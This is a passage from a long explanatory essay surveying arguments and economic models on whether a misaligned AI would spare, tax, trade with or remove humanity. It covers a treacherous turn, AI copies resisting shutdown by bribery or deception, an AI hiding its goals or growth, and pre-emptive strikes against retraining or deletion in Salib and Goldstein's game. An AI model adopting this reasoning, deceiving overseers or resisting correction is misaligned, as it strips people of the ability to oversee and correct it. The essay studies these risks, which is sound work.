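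Krakovna and Kramar partly provide such an account by considering only goals that fit the training. But very different goals can fit it equally well. Suppose an AI accepts shutdown in every test. It may want to do what its overseers ask, or it may be waiting for a chance to resist, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. A proof would have to explain why training made one of these goals more likely than the other. Counting the possible goals on each side would not help because, as Dreamland illustrates, the totals depend on how the goals are divided up.

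The proof would also need to assume something about how the AI turns its goals into decisions. Tarsney and Clark both assume an agent that ranks all its options consistently and maximises expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents that lack a preference between some outcomes, so that they would not favour either a longer or a shorter life for its own sake. If that worked, Clark's argument would not apply to them.

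Researchers disagree about what sort of agent training tends to produce. Clark conjectures that settled goals are the default, because current methods train systems against a fixed measure of success and do not build in uncertainty about what the goal should be. Christiano has argued nearly the opposite, that an AI somewhat willing to accept correction will tend to help people make it more willing, so training that rewards deference could reinforce itself. Clark admits that no result settles the matter, and that training from human feedback could also teach an AI to expect people to catch its errors.

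Finally, the proof would need to show how strong the resulting goals are. By the calculation in the previous section, an AI that gives weight *w* to keeping people alive and well spares them if *w* is greater than roughly *s*, the share of its resources this requires. Establishing the catastrophic claim would require showing that training is likely to leave *w* below *s*, and that *w* would still be below *s* once the AI was capable of taking over.

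## 2022–2026: how long AI would need human labour, and what follows when it does not

An AI that wanted people's land and did not care about their welfare would still have a reason to spare them if it could not keep running without them. AI Impacts argues this in a post that starts from a 2022 remark by Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that if everyone in a society like today's died at once, the AI would probably doom itself too.

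Data centres depend on power grids that people operate and repair. The processors AI systems run on last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, which is spread around the world and has only a few companies at each step. Much of the know-how belongs to engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

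AI Impacts considers several ways an AI might get round this. It might work out every step for itself, but it could not be sure it had succeeded without trying, and killing everyone first would make its survival depend on skills it had never used. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still need to learn a trade. The AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could coerce or persuade the people who have the skills, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries. Or it might not care whether it survived, but then it probably has no long-term goals, and so has less reason to seize everyone's resources.

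These replies work well against an AI that kills everyone as soon as it can, but less well against one that plans ahead. A reader of the post complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. One might be to stockpile chips. Suppose an AI could manage with a tenth of the world's AI chips and store the rest. If each chip ran for six years and the stored ones did not deteriorate, the stock would last 60 years. The AI would still need electricity, but it would have decades to learn to make chips. The reader accepted that an AI would need people for at least some time, and thought the useful question was how long.

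AI Impacts' argument also depends on people being alarmed by an AI that practised making chips. They might be alarmed if it practised in secret, but chip companies want to automate their factories, so an AI could get most of its practice by doing what they asked.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a clear end point for AI's dependence on human labour. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots and industry behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Capable software would not be enough, because if people had still been building and maintaining the power stations, the AIs might not be able to deploy robots fast enough to save the grid.

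She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In June 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between her and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

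Following one chip from the mine to the data centre shows how much there is to automate.

| Stage | What happens | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Miners extract quartz pure enough for chip-making from specialised sites | Operate and repair machinery on site |
| Wafer | Factories melt silicon, grow it into crystals and slice them | Run and maintain furnaces and saws |
| Chip | Lithography machines print circuits on the wafers | Find the right settings for each machine, and fix it when it fails at night |
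| Data centre | Builders put up the halls and technicians install the chips | Construction, wiring, cooling and replacing failed parts |
| Power and networks | Power stations and cables supply the data centre | Maintain the stations, climb poles and work in crawl spaces |

Each stage also needs its own suppliers, such as the makers of the drills and furnaces. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, doubted anyone would have much incentive to automate all of them separately. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these jobs together, much as one kind of training produced AI systems that could write essays, hold conversations and program.

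Robots with arms and legs already exist. Cotra believed manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of them, though she agreed that they were not yet very useful. She mainly blames their software. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially their hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than people. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

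Lee gave more weight to reliability. With the right inputs, a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless to a business. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small wheeled robots that delivered lunches at George Mason University, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them is now far bigger, but they still aren't. He suspects that they need too much repair and human help to be very profitable.

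He also thought it would take ten to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Simple doubling gives a similar answer. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made more than 100 million in total by the 14th year and more than a billion by the 17th. Even if each robot lasted only a week, 100 million would be in use by the 20th year, but nobody would buy robots like that, so production would not keep doubling.

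This is a strong argument about what companies will do, but it applies less well to an AI that wanted to outlast its human workers. Such an AI might accept robots that no business would pay for. Lee acknowledged that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week, constantly repairing or replacing them.

They also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI systems on that work beforehand, because demand for AI chips already exceeds what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. She also expects future systems to be good at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee doubted that automation would speed up chip factories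 much, because he assumed they had already automated most routine work.

In Cotra's other route, which avoids humanoid robots, superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research until they had tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. This resembles the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and Cotra thinks a very low probability would be hard to justify. Lee agreed that a clever enough AI would probably find something, but thought it might take decades.

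Neither forecast comes from a model. Cotra would like to see a detailed map of the AI supply chain showing which jobs people do and which machines do, but nobody has made one yet. Lee would change his mind if manufacturers started making large numbers of cheap, durable humanoid robots. He expects them instead to build specialised machines that do 99 per cent of a job and leave the last 1 per cent to a person.

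### An AI that still needs workers

That last 1 per cent might not protect many people. Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people would not put up with it. Cotra suggested such an AI might need only thousands of workers, but Lee thought it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines and cables are spread across the world and somebody has to be there when a machine fails.

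Suppose Lee is right and an AI needs 40 million workers. Suppose too that each relies on nine other people for food, schooling and care. That makes 400 million people, or about 5 per cent of humanity. The AI would have a reason to keep those people alive and fit for work, but no such reason to keep the other 95 per cent. If the work needed no special skill, the workers would have little leverage, because the AI could replace anyone who refused, though a thousand engineers whose knowledge nobody else had could demand much more.

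An AI also does not have to be self-sufficient to defeat humanity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that it would not have to be superintelligent either. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Because training it would take far more computing than running it, he estimated that its developer could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

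These copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies. Karnofsky thought they could protect some of their servers from shutdown, for instance by bribing, threatening or deceiving people into renting property for them. He compared them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky set aside the question of whether AIs would want to act against people, and assumed that they would all cooperate in doing so. His figures depend on rough estimates of what it would take to train and run such an AI. Even if he is right about everything, the AIs he describes would still rely on power stations and chip factories staffed by humans. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

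AI Impacts therefore has a good argument against sudden extinction by an AI that depends on people, and a much weaker one against takeover. The argument no longer applies once the AI stops depending on people. An AI that planned billions of years ahead would lose almost nothing by waiting 50 years, as with the month's delay that Christiano considered. Waiting would still be risky for it, because people might discover its goals, retrain it or build a rival. The delay would give people time to act, but they would have to notice the problem first.

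### What workers earn when computers can do their jobs

AI could also stop depending on human labour without an attack, as companies replaced their workers one job at a time. If companies automated mines, factories and power stations for profit, they would build the self-sufficient industry that an AI would otherwise have to build in secret. Even if every AI obeyed its owner, people would lose the income and influence they get from being useful.

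The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studied where wages would end up in such an economy. He assumes that computers can do any job, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Employers will then pay a worker at most what it would take to replace them with computers:

wage ≤ *A* × *C*

Here *C* is the amount of computing needed to do the work, and *A* is the value of what one more unit of computing produces. The wage equals this limit when computers and people both do the work.

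Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each worker can do the work of 10 units of computing, and each unit adds $2 an hour to output. Every worker then earns $20 an hour, no matter how much computing there is.

| Units of computing in use | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 99,000 | $200,000 | $20 | 1% |
| 999,000 | $2,000,000 | $20 | 0.1% |

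If everyone stopped work, the economy would lose half its output in the first row but only a thousandth in the last, which is the point of Restrepo's title. The workers are no poorer than before, but withholding their labour would give them almost no leverage.

This is a long way off, by the figures Restrepo cites. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have between 80,000 and eight million times the capacity of the world's computers. Computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. But his source for the world's computers dates from 2023, and an AI may need fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

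Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's work as an argument that most human work will escape automation because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that machines will never take over much of today's work. He means work such as hospitality, crafts and judging, which the economy doesn't need more of in order to grow. The limit on wages applies to these jobs too, since people keep them by accepting less than the computing needed to replace them would be worth elsewhere.

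Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competitive employers would have to pay them at least that much. The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if land and energy are scarce too, the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks AI would help increase the supply of both, and that people would still gain overall because they own the land.

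Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how far wages could fall on the way. In their model, producing anything takes many tasks of differing difficulty, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so having plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. With the values they use in their simulations, and the number of workers set at 1, the wage is

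*w* = 0.5 × (1 − *a*)² ÷ [*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²]²

where *a* is the share of tasks machines can do and *K* is the stock of machines and other capital. The formula holds while workers are scarcer than machines, relative to the tasks left for them. After that the wage is 0.5, which is also what a unit of capital earns. Korinek and Suh start with *a* at 0.608 and *K* at 4.6.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays at 4.6 | Wage if capital is 20 |
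|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.59 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 3.43 |
| 82% | 0.51 | 3.72 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If capital stays at 4.6, wages fall by nearly two-thirds as workers crowd into the shrinking set of jobs that machines cannot do. With more capital, wages rise for a time, because a much larger output depends on the few tasks that people still do. But once machines can do everything, adding more of them does not raise wages.

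A wage of 0.5 is also what a person in this model could produce without machines. That explains why Restrepo finds that total wages rise while Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has only human labour, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers start with 4.6 units of capital each. Under Restrepo's argument, people are guaranteed only what they could make with their bare hands, and in reality they would need land to make even that.

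How soon this happens depends on the pace of automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four simulated scenarios. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before that point. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the third scenario, machines quickly take over most tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains, and wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year. In the fourth, automation stays slow and never finishes, and wages rise throughout. The paper stresses that fast automation can lower wages even if some tasks always remain for humans.

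If the model includes a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages fall to the return on capital even under slow automation with an endless supply of difficult tasks. With the same values as before, wages end up at 0.14 instead of 0.5. Korinek and Suh suggest that society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing, but only as long as people with money preferred to have humans do them.

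### Institutions that needed people

People get more than wages from being useful. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these could not function without people. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being the workers, soldiers and customers the institutions depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

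In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore make what households want, and most households have money to spend because companies need workers. If AI did the work, companies might sell more and more to other AI-run companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies this way, since a firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose to one that did not.

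Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Their need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators have needed police who would follow orders, and some police refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or similar sources. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to listen to everyone else. A government with automated police and soldiers would also have less to fear from protest.

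A similar argument applies to culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear. AI systems that wrote for and talked to each other could keep a harmful ideology going without human followers.

These institutions may not keep each other in check. Voters could make the government tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost a job, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend entirely on the government just as it was ceasing to depend on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government, as tobacco companies did for decades.

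People might lose influence but still live very comfortably, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise distinguishes extinction from a permanent loss of influence, which could happen without any sudden disaster and leave people prosperous.

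In this account, each AI could do what its owner asked while the economy as a whole stopped serving people. None would have to be hostile, deceptive or even misaligned. This danger is different from a misaligned superintelligence, but it raises the same question of what happens to people when those with power over them no longer need them.

### Ownership and votes

The economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was not convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He pointed out that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, yet societies rarely unite in that way. He saw no good argument that AIs would do so either, and expected checks and balances to last. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose influence because many separate companies and governments each find it worthwhile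 to replace them, which does not assume that AIs conspire.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress. If Lee is right about robots, physical work could give people some influence for decades after office work has gone.

Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what people could do if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them. Such an AI could warn its owner, manage their property and negotiate with other people's AIs. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied tentatively that this might not be enough. He thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes cleverer at once, since better diplomats might end an arms race or find new ways to threaten each other.

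People who own shares or land would have an income even if nobody wanted their labour. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people rich, but expect their share of the economy to shrink. Suppose AI-run companies reinvest all their profits and grow by 18 per cent a year, the long-run growth rate in Korinek and Suh's fast scenarios. If households earn the same return but spend a third of it, their wealth grows by 12 per cent a year. Their wealth doubles about every six years, but their share of all wealth halves about every 13.

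People would have little reason to complain about that if prices stayed the same, but rents might rise as fast as the economy, and so faster than household wealth. The same co-author compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a human city. Honest human advisers manage the monkeys' investments, but even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. People who kept the land they lived on would avoid this, as long as nobody could tax them off it or take it. Ownership also offers less to the many people who have little besides their ability to work.

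Votes could help people who own nothing. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, so governments can look after people whose labour they don't need. Norway remains a democracy despite its oil wealth, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the needs that helped to create them. But the Norwegian government still depends on people to staff its army, police and ministries, and most of its pensioners have children who work and vote. No country has yet had a government that could do without soldiers, police, officials and other workers, so it is unknown whether elections would still constrain one.

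## 2024–2026: legal rights, taxation and credit as restraints on a stronger agent

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued for law over shared values by drawing a comparison with emigration. People who had to leave their country would look for somewhere they could earn a living without fear of robbery or murder, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. While robots are roughly as capable as people, Hanson thought, people should want them to be law-abiding and productive. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire. With little to sell, they will mainly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings.

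This argument requires the robots to keep obeying the law but, unlike the arguments from trade, does not require human labour to stay valuable. One reader pointed out that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could presumably give them other values too. Another asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and thought the law would have to stop any of them from gaining central control.

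*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, explains why even indifferent robots might uphold the law. If many agents share power and most are committed to siding with the victim of any theft, a would-be robber has to recruit a majority in secret, and anyone he approaches might report him. Robbing one minority would also make the next robbery easier to organise, and some of the first robbers might be the next victims. Neither reason depends on compassion, but the reply leaves open how much human law does, since most people would not rob the elderly even if they could do so safely.

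This protection depends on how many agents hold power. A million AIs of similar strength would find it hard to plot against people, even if people had almost no power. Three AIs that together were as strong as everyone else would find it much easier, and an AI stronger than the rest of the world combined could ignore the law.

The reply also warns against any obvious line between those the law protects and those it does not. If every AI can see that robbing humans would set no precedent for robbing AIs, each can expect the others to join in without any secret plotting. The reply therefore recommends putting everyone under the same laws from the start.

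### Why both sides might attack

Today's law treats an AI system as its owner's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this could push people and AIs into a war that neither wants. They consider AIs that are misaligned, can plan around what people will do, and are strong enough that either side could win a fight.

A company gains by replacing an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The law lets it do so, and the police would help if the AI resisted. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. A limited strike would only provoke a larger response, so each side would try to put the other permanently out of action. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the choice with these payoffs:

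| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and people likewise do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side ends up with 1,000, though each would get 3,000 if both held off.

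The result depends on how Salib and Goldstein assume each side ranks the outcomes. In their ranking, attacking is better than peace, and being attacked first is worse than mutual war. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

Threatening to punish AIs would not help, in their view, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. They also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. If people grant this right but make the AI spend nearly all its time working for them, the AI might get 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI would then obey, because war would give it only 1,000. But if exploiting an AI with no rights would bring people only 3,999, giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave them with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. They would therefore leave it alone, and the AI would do better to attack.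 The AI also has reason to fear that people will take the right back, since it is a gift from them.

### Small contracts in place of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who damages them or their property. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time to use on its own goals. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could confiscate the computing time. If it had no right to sue, a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted worse terms.

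A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the side that broke it might leave no courts standing and nobody to sue. But courts can enforce a separate contract for each vaccine, one after another. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

They do not discount later gains, and say that doing so would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. For some AIs no number of exchanges would be enough. If each exchange is worth 0.999 times as much to the AI as the one before, even an endless series is worth only

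3 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 3,000

For trade to be worth more than 5,000, that factor has to be above 0.9994. Frequent exchanges make this condition easier to meet. An AI that made 1,000 exchanges a year would only have to value next year's gains at about 55 per cent of this year's.

In the example, the gain from attacking also stays at 5,000 however rich the two sides become. In practice, trade would give people more for an AI to seize, so future trade would also have to be worth more to deter an attack.

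Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,100 to the AI, it should cooperate only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that people will, but if trade is worth 6,000, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein think that passing the law would help by showing AIs that people expected to gain from peace.

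They cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these cases were human, and neither could have replaced the other with machines.

### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

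People and AIs might still fight if one side expected the balance of power to shift. Salib and Goldstein first consider a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Fighting would leave each side with 40 per cent of the original resources on average, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more.

Now suppose the resources yield 100 units a year. A war would permanently cut this to 80 units a year, and the winner would take all 80. People would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war fought this year, but only a 10 per cent chance from next year onwards.

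| Timing of the war | People's expected units a year | AI's expected units a year |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 64 | 16 |
| Next year or later | 8 | 72 |

From next year the AI can insist on at least 72 units, which leaves people with at most 28. Even if they kept all 100 units this year, ten years of peace would bring them

100 + 9 × 28 = 352 units

while attacking now would bring an expected 640. The AI could offer to take only 30 units a year for ever. That would leave people with 70, and both sides would do better than by fighting now. But people have no reason to believe the offer, because from next year the AI could expect 72 by breaking it.

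Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein cite James Fearon's 1995 article on why rational states go to war, and mention the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as possible examples. Here the problem gives people a reason to attack early and the AI a reason to hide how fast it is growing. It would be less severe if people could read the AI's goals reliably, since the AI could then show that it would keep its word.

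Salib and Goldstein think the private law rights they propose avoid the problem because both sides gain from trade. Whether the rights do so depends on how much trade is worth. Suppose trade adds 50 units a year, which a war would end, and the two sides share the gains from peace equally from next year. People would then get 43 units a year, which is still too little to make waiting worthwhile. If trade added 100 units, they would get 68, which would be enough. Even then, peace would be insecure if the AI was likely to stop needing what people sold.

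A known end date would be worse still, because Salib and Goldstein's peaceful result requires the exchanges to have no fixed last round. If everyone knew that the AI would stop needing people in 2050, it would have a reason to attack then. Expecting that, people would have a reason to attack in 2049, which would give the AI a reason to attack in 2048, and so on.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities private, partly to keep the balance of power stable. The law could also stop enforcing the contracts of any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. These precautions are sensible while people can enforce them. They also create the kind of dividing line that the reply to Hanson warned about, because AIs would live under different rules from people and share a reason for resentment.

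### AIs that need nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to what they call moderate-power AIs. An AI that could reliably defeat humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for legal rights are that strong.

They do not assume that every superintelligence would fall into this group. To ignore the losses from war, an AI would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for people to respond. They suggest people might make war less worthwhile for the AI by building a system that would destroy resources it wanted if it took over. Like Ruth's matches, such a system would give the AI a reason to disable it first.

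Like Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep people useful to a much more capable AI that is short of chips. For example, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers and pay them in vaccine designs. If the AI were short of energy instead, they accept that it would seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

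They expect that a more powerful AI would be less likely to run short of energy, since it could develop fusion reactors. But an AI able to do that might also build all the chip factories it wanted, and could then run short of land or ways to get rid of heat, both of which people need too. Trade would still protect people only if what the AI gained from it, plus what it would lose by seizing the resources that keep people alive, outweighed what those resources were worth to the AI.

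### Sanctions and rival AIs

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Thompson argues that even an AI too strong to punish would usually stop short of taking everything. He assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. He then weakens people's position in three steps.

| Situation | Why the AI might hold back | What people get if it does |
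|---|---|---|
| A government can punish it | It would lose more than it stole | The market price for their zinc |
| It is too strong to punish but has rivals | People would move to a rival | Whatever zinc it leaves them |
| It has no rivals | People would produce less | Whatever is left after tax |
| It has one chance to take zinc | People have not yet produced it | Payment in advance |

In the first case, people might respond to theft by taking the zinc back and cutting off the AI's electricity. They will do this only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. If they would lose 5 from a theft and 3 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc instead. If they would lose 8 from punishing it, they will let the theft go, and the AI steals. An AI could exploit this by keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing. But Thompson considers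 each theft separately, and a government might accept a loss on one punishment to deter the next hundred thefts.

In the second case, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. People cannot resist the local AI, but they can take their skills and equipment to a rival. If the AI expects to gain more from their future output than from robbing them now, it limits how much zinc it takes so that they are willing to stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

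People are safer in such a market only if some rival would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be kinder. But the AIs could agree to treat people equally badly, and people cannot take their land with them.

### Taxing people or taking everything

If there is only one AI, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has a stake in its prosperity, because the ruler collects taxes year after year. People who expect to lose everything produce only what they have to.

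Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything, *s* what it then gets in each later period, when people produce little, and *T* what it gets in each period if it instead sets a tax that leaves people willing to work. The AI's discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more patient the AI is.

Taxing for ever is worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + ... = *T*/(1 − δ)

and taking everything is worth

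*S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

The AI prefers to tax if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up now by taxing instead of taking everything. The left-hand side is how much less it would get next period if it took everything now, discounted by one period.

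Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1. The AI taxes if 9δ ≥ 6, which means δ is at least about 0.67. With δ at 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and taking everything is worth 19. With δ at 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and taking everything is worth 11.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. That is plausible if the AI's position is secure, but an AI that saw a 40 per cent chance of losing control to a rival each period would have a discount factor of at most 0.6, which is low enough in this example that it would take everything.

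Thompson also suggests that the AI might encourage people to invest more by promising a fixed tax rate, or a fair hearing before it took anything. Human rulers have sometimes made such promises, but often to parliaments that could refuse them money. People's only way to hold an unbeatable AI to its promise would be to produce less if the AI broke it.

By Thompson's standard, people avoid catastrophe if the AI taxes them. He applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people and wanted to get as much as possible from them over time would feed them, treat their illnesses and educate them if this increased their output. It would have no reason to torture them if torture reduced their output.

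This gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, but only a limited reason to keep them well. It would set whatever tax rate raised the most over time. If people would work just as hard for a tenth of what they produced as for half, it would leave them a tenth. Tax revenue would give it no reason to support people who could no longer work, unless their relatives would otherwise produce less.

### When replacing people pays better

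The AI in Thompson's paper can trade with people, tax them or rob them, but it cannot remove them and use machines instead. Suppose we add that option, which is not in his paper. The AI still gets 10 in the first period by taking everything, but then earns 6 a period by using people's land, mines and energy itself.

| δ | Taxing people | Taking everything, people stay | Clearing people away |
|---|---|---|---|
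| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 604 |

Clearing people away is better than taxing them at every value of δ, because the AI gets more in the first period (10 instead of 4) and in every later one (6 instead of 4). Thompson's result holds only if taking everything leaves the AI with less in later periods than taxing would. If the resources earned the AI only 3 a period without people, it would tax them as long as δ was at least 6/7 (about 0.86).

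Removing people uses up resources, and that loss might deter the AI, but mostly if it is impatient. With a one-off loss of 50 units, the AI still removes them if it is patient enough that δ is above about 0.96. Thompson warns that trying to build AIs that care only about the near future could backfire, because an impatient AI would rob people instead of taxing them. But when machines can use people's resources better than people can, a patient AI is more dangerous than an impatient one.

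The AI would not have to make this choice immediately. It could tax people while it built the machines and get rid of them once the machines were ready, so its early restraint would show only that people were still useful to it.

Leaving would not protect people either, because it would give the AI the land it wanted, and a rival with similar machines would have no reason to let them settle. The reply to Hanson had already warned that AIs might gain by killing people and giving their resources to more efficient replacements. In a footnote, Thompson relies on comparative advantage to keep human output valuable, but comparative advantage does not ensure that people produce more than their resources would yield without them.

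### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is an AI that will have only one chance to take anything from people, so it gains nothing by keeping them productive. It will steal a warehouse full of zinc, but it cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced. People can therefore produce only what they need and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

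Let *E* be the value to the AI of buying zinc from people, *I* what it gets by ignoring them and using its time elsewhere, and β its discount factor for a delivery one period later. It pays in advance if

β*E* ≥ *I*

or β ≥ *I*/*E*. If *E* is 8 and *I* is 6, β has to be at least 0.75. People deliver, because if they broke their promise the AI would come back and take what it could.

People therefore need to offer the AI more than it could gain by spending the same effort elsewhere. If it could mine the zinc itself just as easily, *E* would be no greater than *I*. β would then have to be at least 1, but it is below 1 for any agent that discounts the future. The AI would ignore people, and they would go on producing just enough to live on.

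Being ignored might be acceptable if people kept their land. Thompson assumes that an AI would gain less by stealing from people who produce very little than by ignoring them. That is reasonable for a small stock of zinc, but unmined ore and the fields where people grow their food already exist, so the AI could take them even if people refused to work.

The AI in this case also cannot threaten people who stop working. A stronger party has often been able to make people work without paying them in advance, and Thompson's own discussion of slavery allows for this. Paying in advance works best for skilled or inventive work that is hard to force, and only while the AI cannot do that work itself.

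### Bribing an AI that needs nothing

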